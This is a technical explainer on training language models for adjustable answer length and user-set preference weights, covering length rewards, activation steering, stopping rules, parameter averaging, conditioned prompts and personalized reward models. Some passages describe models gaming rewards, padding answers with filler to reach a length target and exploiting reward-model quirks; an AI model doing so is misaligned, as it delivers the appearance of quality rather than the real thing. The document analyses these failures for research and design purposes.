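SteerLM, which NVIDIA researchers published in 2023, trains an assistant on ratings of single answers. People rate answers on several attributes, and a model learns to predict those ratings so that it can label more data. The assistant then learns to produce each answer from a prompt that includes that answer's ratings. After training, someone can put the ratings they want in the prompt. The original HelpSteer dataset supplies suitable labels, with scores from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

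This gives a set of named levels. A verbosity of 1 means brief for the request at hand, which can be one line for a date and a page for a tax question. That is closer to what most users want than a fixed count, but it doesn't guarantee a particular length.

A length control is hard to train because ratings for verbosity and helpfulness are correlated. Suppose 200 of 1,000 rated answers have a verbosity of 1, and only 10 of those 200 have the top score for helpfulness. When a user asks for low verbosity and high helpfulness, the model has only those ten examples to draw on. It may well produce the usual kind of low-verbosity answer, which is short because it is poor. The developer can fix this only by adding good short answers to the data.

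Two related methods train on more precise signals. Ruler uses special tokens that stand for ranges of length, and PositionID builds word counts into the training text. Both did badly in a comparison in *LARFT* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026), which comes from much the same team as LIFEBench. On Qwen2.5-7B, the average deviation from exact targets rose from 31% to 57% with Ruler and 58% with PositionID. But ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the same data, without special tokens or counts, raised it to 60%. The increase therefore probably comes from imitating that particular data, which mixes targets from 10 to 4,000 words, and may not be caused by the special tokens.

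### Rewarding closeness to a target

Reinforcement learning can reward length directly. LARFT uses the length-only reward that Singhal and colleagues tried in 2023, except that the target comes from the user and changes with each prompt. An answer of L words with a target of c gets a reward of 1 − |L − c|/c, or zero if that is negative. LARFT also trains the model to count the words in its own earlier answers, using the true count as the label. This counting task starts as a small share of the training and falls to zero by the end.

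Counting practice alone hardly changed how well models hit a target length. But models that practised counting first gained 3.9 points more on LIFEBench from the length reward, and combining the two in training added another 3.0 points.

| Model | Mean deviation from target | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38.8% → 20.0% | 76.2 → 74.2 | 73.0 → 71.3 |
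| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.0% → 10.8% | 83.7 → 84.6 | 80.6 → 81.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.7% → 18.0% | 77.3 → 74.8 | 81.2 → 79.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.1% → 12.7% | 82.5 → **74.5** | 85.9 → 81.4 |

The training greatly improves length control, but the losses on other tests are uneven. Zhang and colleagues report a loss of at most about two points on the general knowledge, science and mathematics tests, yet their results show Llama-3.1-8B falling eight points on mathematics. That model's score fell just as much when it was trained with the length reward but without the counting exercise, so the reward is the more likely cause.

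The shape of the reward matters too. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) uses an exponential version, exp(−|L − c|/c). With a target of 200 words, the two rewards compare as follows:

| Answer length | LARFT's reward | Exponential reward |
|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 180 words | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 400 words | 0 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 words | 0 | 0.02 |

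LARFT gives zero reward to any answer at least twice the target length. If every sampled answer to a prompt is that long, GRPO has no training signal, because it relies on differences in reward within the group. The exponential reward still scores a 500-word answer above a 900-word one when both are at least twice the target length. This could matter, since summaries in that project's first trials were up to five times the target length.

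Developers should also choose a reward that fits what they promise users. *A Comparative Study of Reward Functions in learning Prompt-based Length Control* (2025) found that a 1-billion-parameter model met its length condition most often, 70.5% of the time, when trained with a linear penalty on deviation. With a reward that decayed exponentially with distance from the target, the model met the condition 61.2% of the time, but its answers were much closer to their target lengths. The linear penalty is therefore better if only meeting the condition matters, while the exponential reward is better for a user who wants about 200 words.

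None of these rewards depends on what the answer contains, so a model can raise its reward by padding. If a question needs 120 words and the target is 200, the complete answer scores 0.6 under LARFT's formula, and 80 words of filler raise that to 1.0. With LARFT, quality scores on long-form writing rose for three models and barely changed for the fourth, but long-form writing nearly always has room for more material, so short factual questions would be a harder test. For an upper limit, a safer design is to give answers over the limit zero reward and answers within it their ordinary quality score, so that filler gets no credit. Unlike the penalties that shorten every answer, this design doesn't change the length of the model's answers when no limit applies.

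### Steering the model's activations

A model's internal activations contain an estimate of how long its answer will be. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations, to predict that length. The probe used Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the last token of a school mathematics problem, before the model had written anything. Its predictions were off by 42 tokens on average, compared with 59 for always guessing the median.

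They then trained a similar probe to predict, at each token, how many tokens remained, and used its weights to change the length. With h for the activations at one layer, w for the probe's weights at that layer and α for the strength:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

Steering at layer 24 with α from −8 to +8 moved the average solution length smoothly from 155 tokens to 283. The unsteered average was 227 tokens, so steering made solutions up to about a third shorter or a quarter longer on average. At most 2.1% of solutions reached the 1,024-token cutoff.

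Steering adjusts length continuously and needs no preference data, but it is not yet reliable enough for a product. At layer 16, a strength of +4 made most answers run to the cutoff, while at layer 8 the same setting made answers shorter. Merzouk and colleagues chose layer 24 after seeing the results, and they did not measure whether the steered solutions were still correct. That is the crucial question for mathematics, because the missing third may be the working that leads to the answer. More encouragingly, *Length Representations in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that scaling a few length-related units controlled length without losing informativeness, though length and content were only partly separate inside the models it examined.

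### Stopping rules

A developer can also limit length without changing the model, by controlling when it stops. The crudest method is to cut the response off at a fixed length, which always enforces the limit but often ruins the ending. *MA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of operational planning, truncates each brief at 3,000 words. This removed the end of 27 of 30 briefs by Claude Opus 5 and 39 of 50 by Claude Fable 5.1, but none of the 50 by GPT-6 Astra, the longest of which was 2,504 words.

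MinimalLM, the system that Alyosify and colleagues built from an instruction and a guarded early stop, is gentler. At each step it raises the logit z of the token that ends the answer:

$$z' = z + 1.1\; b\,g\,\ell\,m$$

Here m is the gap between that token's logit and the highest one, and the answer ends once the rule closes the whole gap. The factor ℓ rises from 0 to 1 as the answer grows between two set lengths, g depends on how uncertain the model is about the next token, and b is 1 at the end of a sentence or block and 0 elsewhere. Because ℓ is a fraction raised to the power 1.5, it rises slowly at first and faster later. Halfway between the two lengths, with b and g both at 1, the rule closes 39% of the gap.

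The rule can only cut an answer short, since it doesn't change any other token. Asked to explain the base rate fallacy with five examples of its use in political campaigns, Mistral-7B wrote 618 tokens. An early stop without the b factor ended the answer at 390 tokens, partway through the third example. The full system gave all five examples in 421 tokens, because its instruction to answer in about 200 words made the model write more compactly from the start. By itself, however, the instruction saved 68.4% of tokens on Qwen2.5-3B but only 17.5% on Mistral-7B.

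Stopping rules also can't produce very short answers. With the settings that Alyosify and colleagues used, the early stop took effect only after about 380 tokens, too late for someone who wants 100 words. Lowering the threshold would cut off more answers before they made their main point.

*Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026) describes an external program that reports the response's current length to the model at the end of each sentence. Fine-tuning teaches the model to use this information to finish before the response gets too long. However, each interruption disrupts batching, in which a server generates many users' answers together.

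### Choosing a route and testing every setting

| Route | Evidence of control | Measured cost | Failure to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 82% of exact counts from 5 to 12 words for Claude Opus 4.8 | None to the model itself | A change of wording breaks it |
| LIFT | Overruns fall to between 3% and 7% | Small and mixed | Dropped caveats |
| Verbosity rating | Relative levels only | Depends on the data | Short answers that are also poor |
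| Target-length reward | Average deviation of 11% to 20% | Up to 8 points on mathematics | Padding to the target |
| Steering activations | A third shorter to a quarter longer | Accuracy unmeasured | Runaway or garbled answers |
| Guarded early stop, no instruction | 20% fewer tokens | 0.2 points out of 10 | Later items never appear |

Most of this evidence comes from small or old models, and current models follow a plain instruction better. It makes sense to start with a fixed sentence in the prompt, measure how often the model misses the requested length, and train only if those misses matter. If they do, LIFT is the natural choice for an upper limit, and a target-length reward is the natural choice for requests like "about 300 words". Steering and stopping rules require access to the model's internals or its logits, so they are mainly options for open models.

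As with the repetition control, the developer should run the same requests at every setting and compare the results with those from the plain instruction. For named levels, the main measure is the share of requests whose answers get longer from low to medium and again from medium to high. Average lengths can hide failures, because a few very long answers at the high setting will raise its average even if most requests get answers of the same length at every setting.

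The requests should include some designed to expose each failure. A question about combining two medicines tests whether the model keeps the warning at the lowest setting. A question with a one-line answer, such as the boiling point of water at sea level, tests whether it pads the answer at the highest. Some requests should be impossible to satisfy. Listing the 27 countries of the European Union and their capitals takes at least 54 words, so with a limit of 30 the model must exceed the limit, leave some out without saying so, or give part of the list and say that the rest didn't fit. The third option is usually best for the user, but neither LIFT's pairs nor a length reward will teach it unless the developer adds examples.

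## Training one model to follow adjustable weights

A length setting controls one quality, but a user may want to set several at once, such as detail, brevity and factual caution. The usual design gives each quality i its own reward r_i and lets the user choose weights w_i that add up to 1. The assistant should then maximise

$$r_w(x,y)=\sum_i w_i\,r_i(x,y)$$

minus the usual KL penalty. If the weights are 0.6 for detail, 0.3 for brevity and 0.1 for caution, an answer that scores 2, −1 and 1 earns 1.2 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.0.

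A developer could train a separate model for every combination of weights. In steps of 0.1, that would take 11 models for two qualities and 66 for three. Researchers have found several ways to cover the frontier with fewer training runs, though most share linear weighting's tendency to miss points where the frontier dents inward.

### Averaging the parameters of separate models

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, trained one model for each reward, all from the same starting model, and then averaged their parameters θ:

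$$\theta(w)=\sum_i w_i\,\theta_i$$

Suppose one parameter is 0.2 in the model trained for detail and 0.6 in the model trained for brevity. Averaging them with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 gives 0.3. Averaging every parameter this way produces one model the same size as either original, so it takes no more compute to answer. Three qualities need three training runs instead of 66.

Rame and colleagues argue that models fine-tuned from the same starting point stay close together, so a model made by averaging their parameters earns at least the weighted average of their rewards. This result isn't obvious, because a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters, and averaging fails for networks trained from scratch.

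Their main language test used LLaMA-7b and two rewards for summaries, one for completeness and one for factuality. They measured the area between each method's frontier and an ideal point, where smaller is better. On news articles, the area was 0.367 for averaging and 0.340 for models trained separately on each mix of rewards. On Reddit posts, it was 1.176 for averaging and 1.186 for separate training. Averaging therefore came close to separate training, which takes more computation. But a year later, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) found in *Rewards-in-Context* that separately trained models consistently beat averaging on an assistant task.

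### Writing target scores into the prompt

Like SteerLM, Yang and colleagues' method puts the desired ratings in the prompt, but it uses scores from reward models as the ratings. It needs only supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning.

Few answers in ordinary training data score highly on two competing qualities, so Yang and colleagues had the model generate more answers aimed at demanding targets. They kept those in the top 30% on at least one reward and trained the model on them too.

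The user's weights still have to become target scores. With N qualities, the rule is:

$$\text{target}_i=\begin{cases}r_i^{\max} & \text{if } w_i\ge 1/N\\ r_i^{\min}+N w_i\,(r_i^{\max}-r_i^{\min}) & \text{if } w_i<1/N\end{cases}$$

If scores run from −2 to 2, a weight of 0.8 for detail becomes a target of 2, and a weight of 0.2 for brevity becomes a target of −0.4. Equal weights set both targets to 2, which may be impossible for any answer to reach. Even so, this rule worked better than a plain linear one.

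With Llama-2-7B, Rewards-in-Context found better trade-offs than either parameter averaging or five separately trained models, and it took about a tenth of the computing time of the five models. Lee and colleagues later rescored the answers from several methods with reward models not used in training, and the results for Rewards-in-Context collapsed. It had apparently learned the quirks of its reward models instead of the qualities they were supposed to measure.

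### Training over randomly drawn weights

Conditional Language Policy (CLP), from Kaiwen Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Language Policy*, trains a single policy on many weightings. At each step the developer draws weights at random, gives them to the model, and uses the same weights to score its answer. Apart from the KL penalty, the objective for this kind of training is:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{w\sim p}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,w)}\Big[\sum_i w_i\,r_i(x,y)\Big]$$

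Here p is the distribution the weights are drawn from. The same request might appear once with a weight of 0.9 on detail and later with 0.9 on brevity, so the model can earn a high reward both times only by using the weights. CLP can put the weights in the prompt or, as *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes, feed them into the model's attention layers. CLP needs only one training run and one stored model. On two summarisation datasets, its models dominated those from earlier methods.

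Results depend heavily on p, the distribution from which the training weights are drawn. Of three fixed distributions that Lee and colleagues compared, the one that drew mostly balanced weights gave the best results for harmlessness against helpfulness and the worst for humour against helpfulness. Their method, MAESTRO, keeps shifting p during training towards the weightings on which the current policy performs worst. The prompt begins with the weights, in a phrase such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful".

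The next table lists the GPU hours used for training in tests by Yang and colleagues (2024) and Lee and colleagues (2026). Both tests used Llama-2-7B and two rewards, but their set-ups differ too much to compare figures across columns.

| Method | 2024 test | 2026 test |
|---|---|---|
| One model per weighting | 1,477 (5 models) | 102 (11 models) |
| Rewarded Soups | 623 | 19 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 153 | 20 |
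| MAESTRO | – | 9 |

Compared with parameter averaging, Rewards-in-Context used a quarter of the compute in the first test and slightly more compute in the second, so whether it saves compute depends on the implementation.

LambdaMix, from Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, combines random weights with parameter mixing. It leaves the original model W₀ unchanged and gives each quality an adapter, a small set of extra parameters D_i. The user's weights determine the mix:

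$$W(w)=W_0+\sum_i w_i D_i$$

D_i includes a fixed scaling factor. Unlike the models in Rewarded Soups, the adapters are trained together. For each weighting, the mixed model generates answers, which are scored using the same weights. On the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, changing the weights moved the average helpfulness score across a range of 1.93. The range was less than 0.14 when Karouzos and Aletras varied only the mix or only the scoring during training, so both parts were necessary.

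### Editing one weight inside a reward

A developer can also adjust weights before training, if the reward consists of named features. In *Ready to Speak*, Thonet, Rozen and Besacier (2026) used such a reward to train a coffee-shop assistant whose answers a speech program would read aloud. A language model compared pairs of suitable and unsuitable answers and listed 40 features that distinguished them. Another model scored answers from 1 to 5 on each feature, and a Bradley–Terry fit gave each feature a weight. The assistant then trained on its own highest-scoring answers.

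Most of the weights made sense, such as −0.50 for digits and symbols and +0.33 for a conversational tone. But conciseness got −0.12, because "three dollars and forty-five cents" is longer than "$3.45" and the suitable answers were longer in general. The reward had picked up a length bias, which in this case the developers could see in the list of weights.

Setting that weight to zero and training again shortened the average answer by about 23%, from 434.6 characters to 335.6, without lowering the score for suitability for speech, which went from 4.73 to 4.74 out of 5. The answers were still 45% longer than the reference answers, perhaps because features such as sensory description and inviting further questions kept their positive weights.

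The target score misses some errors, however, because it counts patterns such as digits, symbols and web addresses. It does not penalize one of the assistant's answers, which gave the price of a slice of banana bread as "three point forty-five dollars". Thonet and colleagues did not report how helpful the shorter answers were, so the edit may have removed something that customers wanted.

### Whether answers change steadily

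Raising the weight on a quality should raise an answer's score for that quality. Karouzos and Aletras tested LambdaMix at 11 settings, from all the weight on one quality to all on the other. On Qwen3.5-9B, raising a quality's weight lowered its average score in 1 of 20 steps. With the weights in the prompt, this happened in 5 of 20 steps, and the helpfulness score covered a range of only 0.30. The gap between methods was narrower on the smaller Qwen3-4B, where LambdaMix's helpfulness score covered a range of 0.79, compared with 0.58 for the method from *One Model for All* (2026), which explicitly ties the weights to the rewards obtained.

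Some of a slider's settings can also have no effect. In a task of rewriting comments to hide personal details, five of the 11 settings on Qwen3.6-27B gave identical scores.

As with length levels, averages can hide failures on single requests. One test prompt asked about manipulation techniques in marketing. With all the weight on harmlessness, the model declined and scored 10.6 for harmlessness. At equal weights, it explained false scarcity and scored 5.8. With no weight on harmlessness, it scored 7.8, so a user who lowered the weight from equal to zero would have got a more harmless answer.

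An obvious alternative is to describe the weights in a prompt, which requires no extra training. *MATO* (2026) reports that such prompts produced high-scoring answers that were poorly spread across the frontier, while trained methods spread answers well but generally scored lower. A slider based on a trained method can therefore adjust answers smoothly and still give users worse ones than a plain instruction would.

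### Whether one model matches the specialists

A specialist model, trained for one weighting, can be beaten on that weighting by a shared model only if it falls short of the optimum, as real specialists do. At equal weights on Qwen3.5-9B, LambdaMix scored 5.59 for helpfulness and 8.49 for harmlessness, compared with 5.04 and 7.75 for the better of two specialists trained for that balance. It beat all ten specialists tested on both scores, although each had trained on 32,000 answers, as many as LambdaMix used in total. On Olmo 3 7B, however, a system that routes requests among separately trained adapters covered more of the frontier.

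Merging models after training is less dependable. In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) trained models at six weightings of helpfulness and harmlessness, then averaged neighbouring pairs to produce models for the weightings in between. In five of ten comparisons, they detected no difference between the merged model and one trained directly at the same weighting. But at a helpfulness weight of 0.9, the merged model was much less helpful than the directly trained one. They trained each model only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

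### When two sliders move together

Correlated rewards make separate sliders partly redundant. Suppose that two rewards are in standard units and follow a normal distribution in the reference model's answers to a prompt, with correlation ρ. The formula for the ideal policy then gives:

$$\text{change in average } r_1=\frac{w_1+\rho\,w_2}{\beta}$$

Moving the weights from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.9 lowers the first reward by 0.8(1 − ρ)/β. With β at 1, the drop is 1.2 if ρ is −0.5, 0.8 if ρ is 0 (the rewards are unrelated), and 0.016 if ρ is 0.98. In the last case, moving the slider almost its full length hardly changes the answers.

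Tsoi and Dönmez found a pair that close. In answers from their starting model, scores for helpfulness and correctness had a correlation of 0.98. That figure comes from one answer to each of 400 prompts, so it partly reflects some prompts being easier than others, whereas a slider has to choose between answers to the same prompt. Their other measure avoids this problem. It is the share of answer pairs in which the two qualities favour different answers, here according to human ratings. They then trained models at several weightings with a version of DPO that accepts weights:

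| Quality paired with helpfulness | Pairs in conflict | Weightings at which both improved |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 2.7% | All |
| Coherence | 6.7% | All |
| Complexity | 20.2% | 2 of 5 |
| Verbosity | 22.6% | Only with 0.9 on helpfulness |
| Concision | 77.4% | None |

Separate sliders for helpfulness and correctness would only confuse people, since one model can improve both. Concision should have its own slider. The last two rows use the same ratings, with the scale reversed in one of them, so the raters usually found the wordier answer more helpful, whether because of its content or its length.

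The forecast failed on a second dataset, which was rated by GPT-4. Conflict was below 20% for all three pairs, yet no model improved on both qualities. Some models wrote about 970 words with heavy repetition. When Tsoi and Dönmez blocked repeated phrases, length fell by more than half on average and both scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15. Repetition had therefore lowered both scores and caused part of the apparent conflict between qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. A test of independent sliders should record length and repetition at every setting, to check that a "caution" slider is not acting as a second length control.

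### Whether people can choose the weights

Karouzos and Aletras assume that users supply their weights, but in their tests a program swept through the settings. A person would have to know what a weight of 0.4 means, which depends on how the rewards are scaled. If detail scores typically vary by 4 points between answers and brevity scores by 1, equal weights make detail count four times as much as brevity.

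LambdaMix puts the rewards on a common scale before combining them. This improved coverage of the frontier on all four models for helpfulness and harmlessness, but worsened it on two of the four for mathematics problems with added instructions about format, length or wording.

Requiring weights to add up to 1 also means that raising one lowers the others. Suppose a user has 0.4 on detail, 0.4 on brevity and 0.2 on caution, and raises caution to 0.5. Detail and brevity fall to 0.25 each, although the user never asked for less detail.

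Choosing between sample answers is easier for users than setting weights directly. A developer could run all the settings, drop any that another setting dominates or that nobody can tell apart from another, and show users three or four of the rest, each with its answer to the same question. A product could also infer the weights from a user's choices.

Some settings should not be available. On the mathematics task, Qwen3.6-27B gave a correct answer in the required format 95.3% of the time with all the weight on accuracy, but 47.0% of the time with all the weight on following the added instructions. A user who sets a caution slider to zero to remove hedging probably doesn't expect a similar loss of accuracy, so the developer should set a minimum above zero for that slider.

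## Conditioning a reward model on a user's preferences

Many people will never touch a slider, but they do pick between answers, and a developer can infer what they want from those picks. A conditioned reward model uses such information when it scores an answer, so the same answer can score well for one person and badly for another. With z for whatever the model knows about the user, the Bradley–Terry formula becomes:

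$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, z) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1,z)-r(x,y_2,z)\big)$$

Researchers have tried several forms of z, from a sentence about the user to a separate set of model parameters.

### What a shared reward model does with disagreement

A reward model that isn't conditioned on the user's preferences has to fit everyone's choices with one score per answer. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for the information the model is missing, such as who the labeller was or what they needed the answer for. The paper shows that a reward model trained without this information ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. This may not be the ranking that satisfies people most on average.

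Suppose 60 of 100 readers would be 2 points happier with a long answer, and the other 40 would be 6 points happier with a short one. Giving everyone the long answer makes the average reader 1.2 points worse off than giving everyone the short one. But if readers choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, the 60 pick the long answer 88% of the time and the 40 almost never do, so the long answer wins 53% of comparisons. The reward model then scores the long answer 0.12 points higher. The strength of the 40 readers' preference has little effect on the score, because someone who already picks the short answer nearly every time can't pick it much more often.

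The ranking can also depend on an answer that no reader ranks first. Suppose 55 readers rank a long answer first, a short one second and a padded one last, while 45 rank them short, padded, long. If labellers compare only the long and short answers, the long one wins 55% of comparisons and scores higher. If they compare all three pairs equally often, the long answer still wins 55% of its comparisons, but the short one wins 72.5% and scores higher.

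Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy was to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. A developer can tell from a wide range that people disagree, but not which answer suits the person asking. Kim and Kim (2026) tested this method on four types of simulated user in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. It predicted 57.0% of choices correctly, against 57.1% for an ordinary reward model.

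### A length preference as one number

The simplest useful z is a single weight, w, which differs between users. An answer's score is its informativeness plus w times its length in hundreds of words. Suppose a short answer has an informativeness of 0.5 and a length of 1, and a long answer has an informativeness of 1.2 and a length of 3.

| User's w | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 1.2 − 0.6 = **0.6** |
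| −0.5 | 0.5 − 0.5 = **0.0** | 1.2 − 1.5 = −0.3 |

The two answers tie at w = −0.35. A user who picks the short one therefore probably has a w below −0.35. Other pairs tie at other values, because the longer answer adds a different amount of information for its length, so a few choices can narrow the range:

| What the longer answer adds | User picks | Implied w |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 information, 200 words | Short | Below −0.35 |
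| 0.6 information, 100 words | Long | Above −0.60 |
| 0.9 information, 200 words | Short | Below −0.45 |

If the user always picks the answer with the higher score, three choices narrow w to between −0.60 and −0.45. Real people are less consistent. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone with a w of −0.5 picks the short answer in the first pair only 57% of the time, and someone with a w of −0.2 picks it 43% of the time. These rates are so close that telling the two users apart with 95% confidence takes about 66 comparisons on average. If all the scores were five times as far apart, the first user would pick the short answer 82% of the time, and about three comparisons would be enough. A developer needs fewer comparisons when people choose more decisively and when the pairs are ones that different users would judge differently.

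A fitted w also reflects any length bias in the informativeness score. If padding raises that score, a user who dislikes padding will appear to dislike length.

### Describing the user in words

Instead of inferring a user's preferences, a developer can give the reward model a written description of them, such as "wants the main caveat but no background". *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that this works well when the description is right. The benchmark has 2,830 pairs of answers to questions about the arts, lifestyle and society. Each question comes with criteria that reflect what the person who asked it wanted, and Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer to meet the criteria and another to avoid them. Human raters scored how well the answers met the criteria on a five-point scale. They gave 4.8 to 4.9 to the answers written to meet the criteria and less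 than 1.5 to the others.

The best reward model tested, also Gemini 3 Flash, picked the right answer 72.4% to 75.9% of the time, depending on the subject. The models in that comparison were given no information about the user, though Ma and colleagues present the result as a failure of personalisation. To explain why the models still beat chance, Ma and colleagues point to the overlap between personal criteria and ordinary good sense. The preferred answers were also somewhat better in general quality, with raters giving them 4.9 to 5.0 for helpfulness and the others 4.3 to 4.6.

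When Gemini received the user's criteria, its accuracy rose to between 97.8% and 99.1%. The test favoured Gemini, because it had written the answers to fit those same criteria. Still, the result suggests that a strong model can easily apply a clear description of a user's preferences, and that obtaining the description is harder.

Adding ten of a user's earlier posts generally made the reward models less accurate than they were with no information about the user. Ma and colleagues then trained a separate model to turn the posts into a list of the user's likely criteria, which restored the lost accuracy and often raised it above that baseline.

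### Putting past choices in the prompt

A user's past comparisons between answers are more direct evidence of their taste than their old posts. A common design lists a few of these comparisons in the reward model's prompt, with each answer labeled as chosen or rejected, and the model infers the pattern from these examples.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, a September paper, tested whether reward models trained this way pay attention to the labels. They took predictions that the model had got right and swapped the labels on some of the user's examples. They kept only swaps after which every simulated user who fitted the new labels would prefer the opposite answer, so the model should have changed its prediction each time. It did so in only 14% of cases. (The test recorded which answer scored higher, so the scores themselves may have moved more than that.)

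On one dataset, adding the examples raised accuracy on the training data from 48% to 97%, but accuracy on new questions was only 53%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models relied on shortcuts, such as recognising earlier questions. Telling the models to pay attention to the labels did not reliably help, and on another dataset it cut the share of changed predictions from 21% to 8%.

The models were small, with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, and were given four examples per user. When a model is right 53% of the time on a two-way choice, many of its correct predictions are lucky guesses, and there is no reason to expect those to depend on the labels. The result is a reason for caution when training a small reward model this way, but it is weaker evidence about a large assistant with the same examples in its prompt. Swapping the labels is an easy test for any developer to run.

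Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) prove in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* that a simplified one-layer transformer can't fit every new user from choices alone, however many examples it sees. That model averages the user's choices and multiplies the average by a fixed number to estimate the user's preference. But the relation between the two is curved. A score gap of 0.3 gives an average choice of 0.15 on a scale from −1 to 1, while a gap of 3 gives 0.91, so a preference ten times as strong moves the average only six times as much. A multiplier that is right for mild preferences is therefore wrong for strong ones. The limit comes more from the simplified model than from the choices, since ordinary logistic regression can undo the curve if it has enough comparisons.

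Recording how long people take to decide can help measure how strong their preferences are, because they tend to choose faster when the preference is strong. In a standard model of decision-making, the score gap between two options equals the average choice divided by twice the average time. With data from 42 people choosing between pairs of foods, response times raised accuracy for new people from 63.1% to 70.5% with 16 examples each, but only from 58.1% to 60.5% with four. The method would be harder to apply to assistants because longer answers take longer to read, so a slow choice might reflect 800 words of text rather than a weak preference.

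### Learning a vector for each user

Variational Preference Learning (VPL), which Sriyash Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, compresses a user's comparisons into a list of numbers. One network, the encoder, reads the comparisons and outputs a mean and a variance for each number, which together describe where the user's vector z probably lies. Another network scores answers given z. Training maximises:

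$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\big[\log P(\text{chosen}\succ\text{rejected}\mid x,z)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid\text{choices})\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)$$

The first part rewards correct predictions. The KL term pulls every user's distribution q towards the same standard bell curve, to stop the encoder from memorising quirks. It does not involve the assistant's policy.

The scoring network can learn to ignore z if the question and answer alone are enough for it to do fairly well. The encoder then brings the penalty to zero by giving every user the same distribution, and the model scores answers the same way for everyone, as a shared reward model would. Kim and Kim found that this happened at every setting of β they tried when the data had four types of user, who cared respectively about helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions. With their smaller model, VPL worked almost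 perfectly on a toy problem in which people differed only over whether they preferred dogs to cats.

Their repair is to create an opposite for each user by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in every comparison. They train the encoder to give the two users opposite means and the same variance. An encoder that gives everybody the same vector can't meet this requirement. Together with changes to how the vector is transformed and used, this raised accuracy with an 8-billion-parameter model from 57.1% to 62.2%, compared with 57.4% for a shared reward model. With two types of user, the gain over the shared model was only about 1 point. Wang and colleagues later tried the repaired method on their own small models with four comparisons per user, and it beat a shared model by less than a point on the four-type data.

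### Putting personal weights on shared features

The w in the length example is a personal weight on a feature that everyone shares. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025), by Barreto and colleagues, builds a reward model on the same principle, but learns the features from many people's comparisons:

$$r_u(x,y)=\sum_{k} w_{u,k}\,\phi_k(x,y)$$

Each feature φ_k scores the answer differently, and the weight w_{u,k} is how much user u cares about that feature. A new user needs only a few weights, because the features already exist. The sum resembles the one in which people set the weights by hand, except that the model infers the weights and the features have no names. A feature might track conciseness, or a mixture of conciseness and formality.

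A handful of weights is still hard to estimate from a handful of choices. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, therefore keep track of how sure each estimate is. Their encoder turns every comparison i into a position μ_i in a space of preferences, with an uncertainty σ_i, and combines them so that clear comparisons count for more:

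$$\mu_u=\frac{\sum_i \mu_i/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}$$

Suppose the position is just w. If one comparison gives an estimate of −0.6 with an uncertainty of 0.1, and another gives −0.2 with an uncertainty of 0.3, the combined estimate is −0.56. Plain averaging would give −0.4.

Each shared feature has a position in the same space as the user, and the user's weight on a feature depends on how near it is to them. The method can therefore use patterns from the whole population for a user with only one or two comparisons. It also moves a prediction towards 50% when the features relevant to a user point to different answers. On PRISM, a dataset of real people's conversations with assistants (unrelated to the sampling interface of that name), this adjustment cut the typical gap between predicted and actual probabilities from 8.4 percentage points to 2.7.

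### Updating the model for each user

Another way to fit a reward model to a user is to train it a little more on their comparisons. Done naively, this overfits, so *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces Meta Reward Modeling, which trains a better starting point. The method again gives each user weights on shared features, in this case only two features. During training, it takes one step on a small part of a user's comparisons, checks the result on the rest, and adjusts the starting weights and the features so that one step will work better for the next user. It emphasizes users whose choices it still predicts badly.

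The length example shows why the starting point matters. Suppose a user picks the short answer and the training step has a size of 0.1:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_0 + 0.1\times\big(1-P(\text{short}\succ\text{long})\big)\times(1-3)$$

If w starts at −0.3, the model gives the short answer a 47.5% chance of being chosen, so the step moves w to about −0.41. That is past the tie at −0.35, so the model now ranks the short answer first. If w starts at 0, the same choice moves it only to −0.13, and the model still ranks the long answer first.

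Wang and colleagues' own method, a form of test-time training, writes the comparisons directly into some of the model's parameters. Let k be the model's internal summary of an answer. In a simplified one-layer version, the change in a new answer's score is:

$$\Delta r(y)\;\propto\;\sum_i \big(k_i^{\text{chosen}}-k_i^{\text{rejected}}\big)\cdot k(y)$$

Answers score higher if they resemble the ones the user chose and lower if they resemble the ones the user rejected. If k were just length and the user had chosen 100 words over 300, each further hundred words in a new answer would lower its score by 2 units. Swapping the labels reverses the sign of the sum, so the labels are more likely to affect the model's predictions. In the label-swapping test, predictions changed 78% of the time, up from 14%. The update needs no conventional training step, and scoring took a little over half as long as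 with the examples in the prompt.

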